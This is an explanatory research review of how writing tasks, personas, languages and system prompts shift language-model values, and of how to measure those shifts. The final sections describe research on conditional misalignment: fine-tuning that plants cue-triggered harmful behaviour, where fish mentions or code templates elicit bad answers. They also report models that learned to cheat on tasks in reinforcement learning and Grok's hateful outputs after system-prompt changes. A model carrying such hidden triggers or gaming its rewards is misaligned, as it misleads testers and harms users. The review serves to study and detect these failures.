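In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept opinions out of the prompt and changed only what the model was writing: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). They also asked the question without a writing task. For each task, they named the piece of writing at the top of the prompt and, after options A and B, told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The model could write up to 768 tokens (pieces of words) before it chose.

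In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were largely matters of fact. In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes similar to those Mazeika and colleagues had used, and the researchers fitted utilities separately for each writing task. The two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

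To find out whether changing the task mattered more than trivial changes, they repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded prompts and at several temperatures. Each comparison in the table tests whether the model's choices on one trait differed between two conditions.

| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 | 10% |
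| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The test used a 5 per cent significance level, so about one comparison in twenty would be significant by chance alone. The temperature result is therefore what we would expect if temperature had no effect, and the result for wording is only slightly higher. The task clearly had an effect, but 37 per cent is a rough guide to its extent. When the researchers compared tasks again using the reworded prompts, 31 of the 60 comparisons were significant, and at lower temperatures between 25 and 31 were. The test also adds up shifts over 105 pairs of countries, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

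Another test, which looks at each country's rank on each trait, found a smaller difference between the effects of task and wording. Changing the task produced a significant change in 76 per cent of cases, and changing the wording did so in 34 per cent. A tester who writes only one version of each task may therefore mistake an effect of its wording for an effect of the task.

Across all five models, the share of significant comparisons between tasks was again 37 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest share, at 25 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest, at 55 per cent. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the task increases with capability. But small shifts are easier to detect in a model whose answers vary less when it repeats a task, so the significance counts alone don't establish that.

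### Stable rankings with unstable details

The utilities also varied between tasks. Although the rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of tasks, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair.

Both can be true because, as with the original utilities, a correlation across very different outcomes barely registers swaps between close ones. The formula for the rank correlation is

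ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of outcomes and d is how many places each one moved. If all 50 outcomes moved by four places, Σd² would be 800 and ρ would still be 0.96.

The 60.8 per cent figure is high partly because each outcome had ten chances to change, one for every pair of tasks. In a single comparison, about 22 per cent of outcomes changed significantly. The share was highest for outcomes about animals, at 34 per cent, and lowest for world events, at 7 per cent. For human lives it was 24 per cent.

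The researchers also measured *exchange rates*, which compare how much a model values two outcomes. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every task and divided one outcome's utility by the other's. Fixing the zero point and taking a ratio makes utilities from separate fits comparable. Suppose that when the model writes a school essay, saving 100 elephants has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, but when it writes a vlog script, the utilities are 1.6 and 2. The exchange rate would fall from 2 to 0.8, a 2.5-fold change.

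That is close to the typical result. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged over the models. Sampling noise inflates this figure because it compares the two most extreme of five estimates. The average change between two contexts was 1.55-fold. The median is a better summary than the mean because ratios become huge when the second utility is near zero. When the researchers used a large sum of money as the fixed comparison, the value of a human life still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

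Such shifts can reverse a priority that matters for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It did so for two regions in a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. A developer who tested only the bare question would have missed this preference.

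### The bare question is also a context

The plain prompt is unusual among the contexts a tester compares. A question with no task attached resembles a quiz or a survey more than a request for help. Few users of a commercial product send a plain prompt, because the operator has already added a system prompt.

In the country experiment, all five models favoured the Global North more under the bare question than on average across the contexts, and favoured the Global South more in a vlog script. Kerche and colleagues had earlier used bare questions to argue that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. According to Trhlik and colleagues' results, bare questions elicit answers near the most pro-North end of a model's range. Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 and Claude leaned towards the Global South overall on matters of taste. In the utility experiment, the bare question was the second most unusual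 context, after the Reddit post. Models also reasoned about it in a formal, essay-like style and hedged more than in any other context.

If the baseline is unusual, ordinary contexts can appear to cause a shift. Suppose a model recommends the promotion 62 per cent of the time when asked the bare question, and between 48 and 52 per cent of the time in a newsletter, an email, a report and a chat. All four tasks lower the rate by at least 10 points from the bare question, but their rates are within 4 points of each other, so the bare question is the exception. A tester should keep the bare question for comparison with earlier studies, and also compare each context with the average of all of them.

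### Changed preferences or changed guesses

All these results are also consistent with the model's preferences staying the same. The writing task may have changed only the model's prediction of what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues concede that their experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a change in preferences.

Some of the evidence supports the critic. A vlog script is written in the first person for someone else to deliver, so a preference stated in it belongs partly to an imagined vlogger. This is close to role-play, even though no one assigned a persona. Mazeika and colleagues found that placing unrelated software logs before a question hardly changed a model's utilities. That also fits the critic's view, because the logs contain no clue to what a reader would like.

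Other results are harder to explain this way. Differences between tasks were significant in 31 per cent of comparisons even for democracy and life expectancy, where a reader's taste should not matter, although the shifts were small. The main patterns also persisted when the models had to answer with a single letter, so they can't come only from composing a text for an audience.

The critic's argument also applies to the bare question. In a July 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, xAI explained how its chatbot Grok 4 had been responding when a user asked "What do you think?" xAI said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or its owner Elon Musk had said on the topic, in order to align itself with the company. If a guess about what someone wants disqualifies the vlog answers as evidence of a preference, it disqualifies this answer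 too, and the critic would need another way to find the stable preferences.

If a value is inferred from outputs, the shift is real under either explanation, and the newsletter's readers receive the changed advice whatever caused it. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the model is guessing what the user wants, the operator may be able to correct it by stating what the user wants. A tester can check whether the model is guessing by adding a sentence to every task saying that the user has no preferred answer and will act on the recommendation. She can also have the model choose before it learns what it will be writing. If the differences between tasks largely disappear, guesses about the reader probably caused them. If they remain after the added sentence, either the model ignored the sentence or its priorities depend on the task.

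### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Changing a system prompt can affect a model's answers on unrelated topics, as happened with the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. According to xAI's account in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone altered Grok's system prompt without authorisation on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then raised the subject in unrelated conversations. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that when a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then went on a tirade about "white genocide" in South Africa. A test that asked only about South Africa would have missed the effect on other conversations.

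In July 2025, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to a new line in the system prompt, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. In the apology that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI instead blamed an update that had reactivated old code for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had brought back a set of discarded instructions.

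xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find which ones matter, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. The other two were about style. They told Grok to reflect the "tone, context and language of the post" and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. According to the statement, which Willison (2025) also quotes, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

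xAI had an interest in blaming a short-lived update, but it and NPR both attributed the problem to the instructions rather than the model's weights. Comparing checkpoints under a fixed prompt would not have revealed it. xAI's account also suggests that two instructions with no political content helped change the values in Grok's replies, and that the effect depended on what other people had already written. A tester has to ask questions within hostile threads as well as on their own to catch that kind of failure.

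The New York Times measured a less dramatic change. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under xAI's successive system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

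By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A single average would have hidden much of the change. The Times took the leftward shifts as a sign that Musk had little control over Grok's answers. But the limits may lie in what xAI wrote rather than in what a system prompt can achieve, because the detailed portraits used by Bućan and colleagues moved a later version of Grok a long way in every direction. A general instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify a position on abortion.

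Outsiders usually can't see an operator change its system prompt, but they can detect the effects. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, ask a chatbot the same questions several times on two occasions and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the lists for each occasion and measure how similar the two averages are. They then repeatedly shuffle the answers to each question between the two occasions. If the real averages are less similar than those in at least 95 per cent of the shuffles, they conclude that something has changed.

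xAI never published the altered prompt from May, so Kröger and Barkett tested the method on the public Grok 4 prompt and a version that they had rewritten from a conservative Christian viewpoint. The method detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons without one. It can't tell a change of values from a trivial edit, however, and even typing errors in a system prompt can set it off. An outside tester could run it daily on a few questions and repeat her full set of value measures after an alarm. At the 5 per cent threshold she should expect a false alarm about every three weeks, so she should first check whether a fresh batch of answers raises it again.

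## Which change of context moves values most

Personas, languages, system prompts and writing tasks can all change a model's answers, but most studies measure the change in their own units. Political portraits moved seven models by an average of 24 to 33 points on a 100-point compass, and changing the writing task made 37 per cent of comparisons between countries differ significantly. These effects can't be ranked by size because they come from different questions, models and scales. The best evidence comes from studies that change several features of the prompt and measure every change in the same way.

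### Language, country and persona on one scale

Wedgwood and colleagues gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 pairs of language and country, such as Hindi with India. They asked each question in four ways. The first prompt was only the question, in the local language. The second added that the user came from the country, the third told the model to answer as if it came from there, and the fourth asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

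The table shows the average shift from each model's answer to the plain English question, with directional alignment in brackets. On a question with four ordered answers, moving one step counts as a shift of 0.33.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Country persona | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.166 (0.007) | 0.193 (0.031) | 0.261 (0.073) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.150 (0.018) | 0.192 (0.019) | 0.209 (0.019) |
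| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 (0.012) | 0.168 (0.038) | 0.216 (0.059) | 0.238 (0.075) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 (−0.034) | 0.169 (−0.007) | 0.216 (0.020) | 0.255 (0.034) |

The shifts grow from left to right in all four models, but the last three columns also include the effect of language, since the researchers translated the country prompts too and compared them with the same English baseline. Subtracting the first column doesn't remove that effect, because the columns measure how far answers moved from the baseline but not in which direction. Suppose translation moves an answer from 2 to 3 and the persona then moves it from 3 to 1. Both answers are one step from the baseline, so subtracting gives zero, although the persona moved the answer by two.

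The first column probably also understates the effect of language. The study has 21,008 rows of results, which equals 16 model and prompt combinations × 13 pairs × 101 questions. The language-only averages therefore seem to include Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, where the language-only prompt is the same as the baseline and should produce almost no shift. Averaged over the other ten pairs, the language shifts would be about 0.14 to 0.18, which overlaps the range for naming the user's country. A country persona still shifts every model more than language does, but for GPT-5.4 the difference shrinks to 0.193 against roughly 0.178.

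A larger shift doesn't always bring a model closer to what people in the country say. Claude's shift grew from 0.150 to 0.209 across the three country prompts while its alignment stayed at about 0.019. When Qwen predicted the answers of people in Great Britain, Canada and the United States, its answers moved away from theirs on average. About a quarter of its answers for those countries improved and about 40 per cent got worse.

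The third-person prompt produced the largest shifts, but it is the weakest evidence of a change in values. With this prompt, the model predicts other people's answers, and it can predict that most Jordanians will say God is very important without changing its own stance. For the same reason, a tester who writes "How would a nurse answer?" in one condition and "Answer as a nurse" in another should expect different results.

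### Separating the country from the language

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* varied country and language separately. Three models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two judge models scored how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5.

In all three models, naming the country in an English prompt moved the advice further away from individualism than using the local language without naming the country did. Naming the country moved it by 1.21 standard deviations in Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.61 in GPT-5.4 and 0.55 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while using the local language moved it by 0.75, 0.32 and 0.39. These sizes are rough because both comparisons use the same ten English answers per model, and the paper warns that the sizes partly mix differences between countries with differences between prompts.

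When the prompt named the user's country, changing only the language moved the average score by less than 0.15 points in all three models. It moved Gemini towards individualism, although using the local language without naming the country had moved Gemini the other way. The effect of language depended on whether the prompt named the user's country, so a tester can't measure the effects of language and country separately and add them.

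Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, found a similar dependence in JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option and writes no text. They asked it 24 questions about cultural values in English and Arabic, with 12 Saudi personas, 12 matching American personas and no persona. Asking in Arabic without a persona did not make JEV answer as it did with the Saudi personas. In both languages, its answers without a persona were closer to those of the American personas than to those of the Saudi ones, but clearly different from either group's. Measured along the line from the American personas' answers (0) to the Saudi personas' answers (1), they were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, though they also lay well off that line.

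The persona had less effect in Arabic. Switching from an American to a Saudi persona reproduced 87 per cent of the published difference between the two countries when the test was in English, but 62 per cent when it was in Arabic. When Asseri and Asseri put the persona description in one language and the questions in the other, the effect weakened mainly when the questions were in Arabic. They also found that changing the persona's age shifted the answers about as much as changing its nationality. Where persona ranks among changes of context therefore depends on which of its traits a tester varies.

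### Stated politics against other details

A model has much less to infer when a prompt mentions a person's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the user and measured the political stance of the models' writing. The user's stated ideology explained 6 to 37 per cent of the variance not explained by other factors, depending on the model. No other detail in the biography explained more than 1.9 per cent in any model.

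Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the effects of giving the model a political persona, describing the user as belonging to a political group, and having the user state an opinion. The models then commented on short news items written to support both sides, and three judge models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

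The study tested five models on all the combinations. The model's own persona explained the most variation in three of them, at 21 to 25 per cent. The user's identity explained the most in o4-mini, and the two were nearly tied in Mistral Small. Most interactions accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation, so the effects were nearly additive, unlike in the two studies of language and country.

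Whether identity or a stated opinion moved a model's scores more depended on the model, so testing one model isn't enough to rank them. Fu and colleagues tested both signals on 13 models and measured the gap between a model's scores under right-wing and left-wing versions of each. In Kimi K2.5, identity produced a gap of 15.8 points, while a stated opinion produced a gap of 5.2 points in the opposite direction. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gaps were 4.6 points for identity and 10.3 for opinion. Across the 13 models, the two sensitivities had a rank correlation of −0.76, meaning that models more sensitive to one signal tended to be less sensitive to the other.

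### Why variance shares mislead

Two studies seem to disagree on whether the model or the prompt matters more. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models three political questionnaires with ten differently worded introductions. The choice of model accounted for 90 to 98 per cent of the variation on the five axes reported, and the wording for less than 2 per cent. In the study that put political portraits in the system prompt, the portrait accounted for 88 to 93 per cent of the variation and the model for less than 3 per cent.

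Both results can be right. Bućan and colleagues explain that the earlier study kept the persona fixed and varied the wording, while theirs did the reverse. A variance share is a factor's share of the variation within one study, so it depends on what that study varied. A study that never changes the persona can't detect its effect, and one that includes revolutionary and authoritarian personas will make almost every other factor's share look small.

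The share of variance due to personas or languages depends heavily on which ones are tested. Suppose two personas move a score to 10 points above and 10 below its average, and two languages move it to 2 above and 2 below. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the personas contribute 100 and the languages 4. The personas therefore account for 100/104, or 96 per cent, of the combined variance. If milder personas move the score by only 1 point either way, they contribute 1, and their share falls to 1/5, or 20 per cent. The languages' share rises from 4 to 80 per cent, although their effect on the score has not changed.

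Variance exaggerates the contrast between personas and languages because it squares differences. In the first version, the personas moved the score five times as far as the languages did but accounted for 25 times as much of the variance.

A factor's share also depends on which variation is counted in the total. Bućan and colleagues combined 70 answers into one score before dividing up the variation, which removed the differences between questions. Fu and colleagues scored each dilemma separately, and 58 to 66 per cent of their variation lay between individual items. This alone would make Fu and colleagues' 25 per cent for a persona look small beside Bućan and colleagues' 88 per cent for a political portrait. The share also depends on the outcome measured. In Fu and colleagues' study, the persona explained up to 25 per cent of the variation in a model's answers, but at most 1.3 per cent of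 the variation in how far the user's signals moved those answers.

Differences between models can account for nearly all the variation in scores even when those differences are small. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models political questionnaires, 96.3 per cent of the Political Compass placements fell in the left-libertarian quadrant.

A tester should report how far each dimension moves the answers, in points or percentage points, along with the share of variance it explains. She should also choose the levels of each dimension by the same rule, such as taking the personas, languages and instructions that occur most often in the product. If she compares two everyday languages with two extreme ideologies, the difference in their effects will mostly reflect how she chose them.

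### Generalizability theory

The simplest way to divide up variation has two parts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) writes it as

Var(C) = average of Var(C | s) + variance of Mean(C | s)

where C is a model's political score and s is the prompt. The first part is the scatter within a prompt and the second is the spread between prompts, the same division as between robustness and susceptibility in the persona tests. This separates noise from sensitivity to the prompt, but it doesn't show whether a prompt moves every question a little or a few questions a lot.

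*Generalizability theory* splits the second part further. Psychologists developed it to find out how much a person's test score depends on who marked the test and which questions it contained. For a sweep on one model, each answer becomes a sum:

answer = overall mean + context + item + context × item + noise

The context term is large if the Arabic prompt raises scores for family duty on every question. The item term is large if some questions draw high scores in every context, which is harmless. The interaction term is large if Arabic changes the answers about ageing parents but not those about neighbours. If the sweep includes several models, a model × context term shows whether the nurse persona shifts some models' scores more than others'. A statistical program estimates the variance of each term from the full set of answers.

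The item-level variation in the study by Fu and colleagues shows why the extra terms are useful. Some of it may come from news items that draw right-leaning comments under every persona, and some from items whose comments shift under only one persona. A developer would worry much more about the second kind. Separating the interaction from noise requires repeated answers for each item in each context, because a single answer contains both.

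The estimates also show which additional answers would reduce the error most. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) is a tutorial that uses simulated data in which models rate 120 pieces of student writing. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agree at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 once differences between equally acceptable prompts and models count as error. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, because repeating a prompt averages out the noise between runs but not the effect of that particular prompt. Four ratings, from two prompts on each of two models, raise it to 0.88.

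Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the method to real answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judge models accounted for 43.8 per cent of the uncertainty in the average score. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5 per cent, but its interaction with the judge accounted for 12.4 per cent, so a tester who looked only at the first figure would have dropped a factor that mattered. In sweeps with free-form answers, swapping the judge could also change the scores more than swapping the context does.

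The method can also reveal a problem that all models share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of the error. Most of the rest came from lessons and rating tasks that the models misjudged in the same way, so switching models would have helped little. If Hindi shifted every model's answers equally, a comparison between models would not reveal the shift.

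Generalizability theory requires the tester to say which contexts she regards as interchangeable, but this doesn't solve the problem of chosen levels, because the answer still applies only to contexts of that kind. Estimates from a few levels are also very imprecise, so testing three languages can't establish how much language matters in general. In Kishore's example, the variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

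### Prompt specification curves

A *specification* is one complete set of choices, such as a model, a persona, a way of phrasing the question and a temperature. To draw a *specification curve*, a researcher lists every combination she could defend, calculates the same statistic for each and sorts the results from lowest to highest. Marks under the curve show which choices produced each result, so she can see what unusual results have in common.

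In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied this to language models that stand in for survey respondents. Their grid had 2,592 cells across six models, and they analysed 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. The expected difference between the two parties' supporters appeared in 95 per cent of specifications on two questions and 83 per cent on the third. The size of the effects depended on the topic. On gun control, the phrasing of the question accounted for 16 per cent of the variance and the model for 6.5 per cent, while on the other two questions the model accounted for more than the phrasing.

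Some findings depend on which version of an experiment is run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports results from 2,430 defensible versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show, so a researcher who had run only one version could have reported almost any conclusion.

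To rank context dimensions, the tester calculates in each specification whether one dimension moves the answers further than another. If changing the persona moves them further than changing the language in 95 of 100 specifications, the order hardly depends on the other choices. If it does so in 60, the tester should look at what the other 40 have in common. Generalizability theory shows this less directly because it gives the average size of each component, not how often a conclusion reverses. However, the specification curve gives every specification the same weight, including ones that no user would ever write, and someone still has to decide which specifications are defensible.

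### A provisional ranking

On current evidence, the order from the strongest influence to the weakest is:

1. explicit instructions or statements about values
2. personas that don't state any values
3. the task the model is carrying out
4. the language of the prompt
5. paraphrase

The table shows what supports each comparison.

| Comparison | Basis | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values above other personal details | Direct | *Framing the Narrative* |
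| Country persona or label above language | Direct, with an imperfect baseline | Wedgwood and colleagues; *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* |
| Task above paraphrase | Direct | The writing-task study |
| Persona above task | Inference | Separate studies with different scales |
| Task above language | Inference | Separate studies with different scales |
| Language above paraphrase | Inference | A translation is also a rewording |

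The first step is well supported when the prompt states someone's ideology or tells the model what to believe. The evidence is weaker when the user only mentions an opinion, given how Kimi K2.5 responded to one.

Ranking personas above tasks is harder to justify. Utilities differed far more between two politicians' personas than between writing tasks, but those results come from different experiments, and a famous politician's name gives the model a lot of information about values. Nobody has shown that an ordinary persona, such as a nurse, changes answers more than a task such as writing a newsletter.

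The order of task and language in this ranking could easily be reversed. The differences between writing tasks appeared in all five models tested, whereas language barely affected GPT-5.4's votes on Swiss ballot questions but changed half of Mistral's. The task's effect therefore looks more consistent across models, but not necessarily larger. Where language ranks also depends on whether the model's reasoning changes language too, since the reasoning language moved average moral verdicts more than the prompt language did.

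Changing the language probably moves values more than paraphrasing does because a translated question differs from the original in wording as well as in language. It is less clear how much the language itself adds. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the official Political Compass in each language and still attributes the differences in its results to language and questionnaire version together.

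Wherever researchers compared paraphrasing the prompt with changing the persona or the task, paraphrasing had the smallest effect or nearly the smallest. In *Stable Personas* (2026), which gave models characters with different levels of ADHD traits, the persona accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation and the wording of the prompt for under 1 per cent. However, that study tested traits rather than values, and its personas described the same traits that it measured. Paraphrasing can affect stated values more than revealed ones. *Knowing But Not Doing* found that rewording moderately changed the values models reported but hardly changed their decisions.

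The ranking is based on averages, mostly from forced choices in short conversations. A low-ranked change of context can still have a very large effect on one model, as changing the language did on Mistral's votes.

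## How training can change values in only some contexts

Most of the comparisons so far concern a single version of a model, but further training can also change how its values differ between contexts. After an update, the relocation company's assistant might start assuring customers that ageing parents always manage, while the same checkpoint still answers the plain question with care. This would be conditional drift. The clearest evidence that it can happen comes from models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned on harmful examples.

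In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained none of this. Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour beyond the subject of the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a change counts as emergent misalignment only if it is a real change in behaviour and not just a loss of ability.

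### Harmful behaviour behind a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied what happens when harmful training data is mixed with harmless data, as it usually would be in practice. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, where every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. They then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to cooking, each in a generic version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

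After training on a mix with 20 per cent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. But 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3 per cent were misaligned when the question was about making quick money in the maritime industry. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either.

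In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the model the eight generic questions with and without a system prompt that told it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python text.

| Model | No system prompt, every mix up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
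| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Diluting the insecure code with other data worked well for the plain questions but not for the others. Cutting the code from 90 to 20 per cent of the data lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt by less than 3 percentage points.

### Why the model learns the condition

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has two effects. It shifts the model's behaviour in general, and it ties some behaviour to features of the training examples, such as a code template. A simplified calculation shows why mixing in good data favours the second effect. Fine-tuning lowers the *loss*, which measures how improbable the model finds the example answers. Suppose 20 per cent of the examples have bad answers, and all of those mention fish. A model that ignores fish can do no better than to give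 bad answers a probability of 0.2 everywhere, and its average loss is

−(0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8) ≈ 0.50

A model that gives bad answers only when fish appear can bring this loss close to zero. If every example were bad, a model could reach zero by giving bad answers whether or not fish appear. Including good examples therefore favors a model that separates the two contexts.

The cue does not have to match the training data exactly. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the centre tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads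 more to prompts that share the training data's task than to prompts that share its topic. Training on bad medical advice should then affect financial advice more than summaries of medical articles. Testers who know what the training data contained can use it to choose which contexts to test.

### Attempts to remove the effect

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it by training it on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The repair nearly worked. When the prompt included a Python template, 0.41 per cent of answers (about ten in 2,400) were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without the template. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Ordinary conversations rarely look like a Python template, so training on them puts little direct pressure on the model to change how it responds to one.

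In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give another reason to be cautious about such repairs. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the training answers.

Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic case in which more misalignment remained after safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the models worked as agents.

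An *inoculation prompt* is an instruction added to harmful training examples to make the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Misalignment fell in standard tests but returned under harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

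The rate was especially high under a prompt that closely followed the lines xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code misbehaved under that prompt. A system prompt that passed testing on one checkpoint can therefore cause harm on a later one, even if nobody has edited the prompt.

The triggers can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, 90 training examples gave answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but they nearly always did with the inoculation prompt, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without inoculation. Some also did when the prompt told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training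 runs, and when the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only prompts that closely resembled it acted as triggers.

Training on a model's own outputs helped in some cases. The researchers had models give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either its own answers or those of Qwen3-32B. When they repeated the inoculation prompt in the test, the misalignment rate was 11.6 per cent after training on its own answers and 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen's. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer triggered misalignment in the version trained on its own answers. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

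Training on answers that included written reasoning lowered DeepSeek's rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. Training on the same answers without the reasoning lowered it to 6.3 per cent, so the reasoning accounts for only about 3 points of the drop.

In each of these tests, the treatment reduced the general shift more reliably than the shift tied to a cue. An inoculation prompt may even strengthen that tie, because it gives the model a recognisable context to associate with the behaviour.

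### Acceptable data that causes harm elsewhere

Filtering out harmful examples may not be enough to prevent all this, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four small open models on answers that were acceptable in their own domain, then asked questions from a domain where the same behaviour would be wrong. The table gives the range of misalignment rates across the four models.

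| Value tested | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Choosing farm animals by sex | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | Keeping and sharing research data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | Describing risky acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

After any of this training, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2 per cent of the time on the eight general questions from the emergent misalignment research. The harm stayed mostly within the matching domain. A model trained on farm animals became much worse on gender equality and only a few points worse on privacy.

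Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to how models represent questions internally. A question about which calves to keep has a similar structure to one about which job applicants to keep, so the original model represents them similarly. Training that changes its response to the first therefore also changes its response to the second. When the researchers made the representations of the two kinds of question less similar during training, misalignment fell in most settings.

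This explanation also fits the remedy that worked. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably reduce the privacy failures, but adding 50 good answers about users' privacy brought the failures back to about their original level. To write such answers, the developer has to know which domain is at risk.

The experiment made the transfer easy because a language model wrote each test question as a counterpart to a training example. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. To test whether existing data could have the same effect, the researchers picked 391 examples from the public dataset Dolly that involve choosing between options. One asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples became more willing to choose between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.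 For instance, they were more willing to name kinds of job applicant to avoid. However, the researchers had selected the first set because it might cause this problem.

The cue in this study is the subject of the question, not the system prompt as in the coding experiment. A sweep with questions only about careers and family duty could therefore miss a loss of respect for privacy, however many personas and languages it covers.

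### Changes in one language or persona

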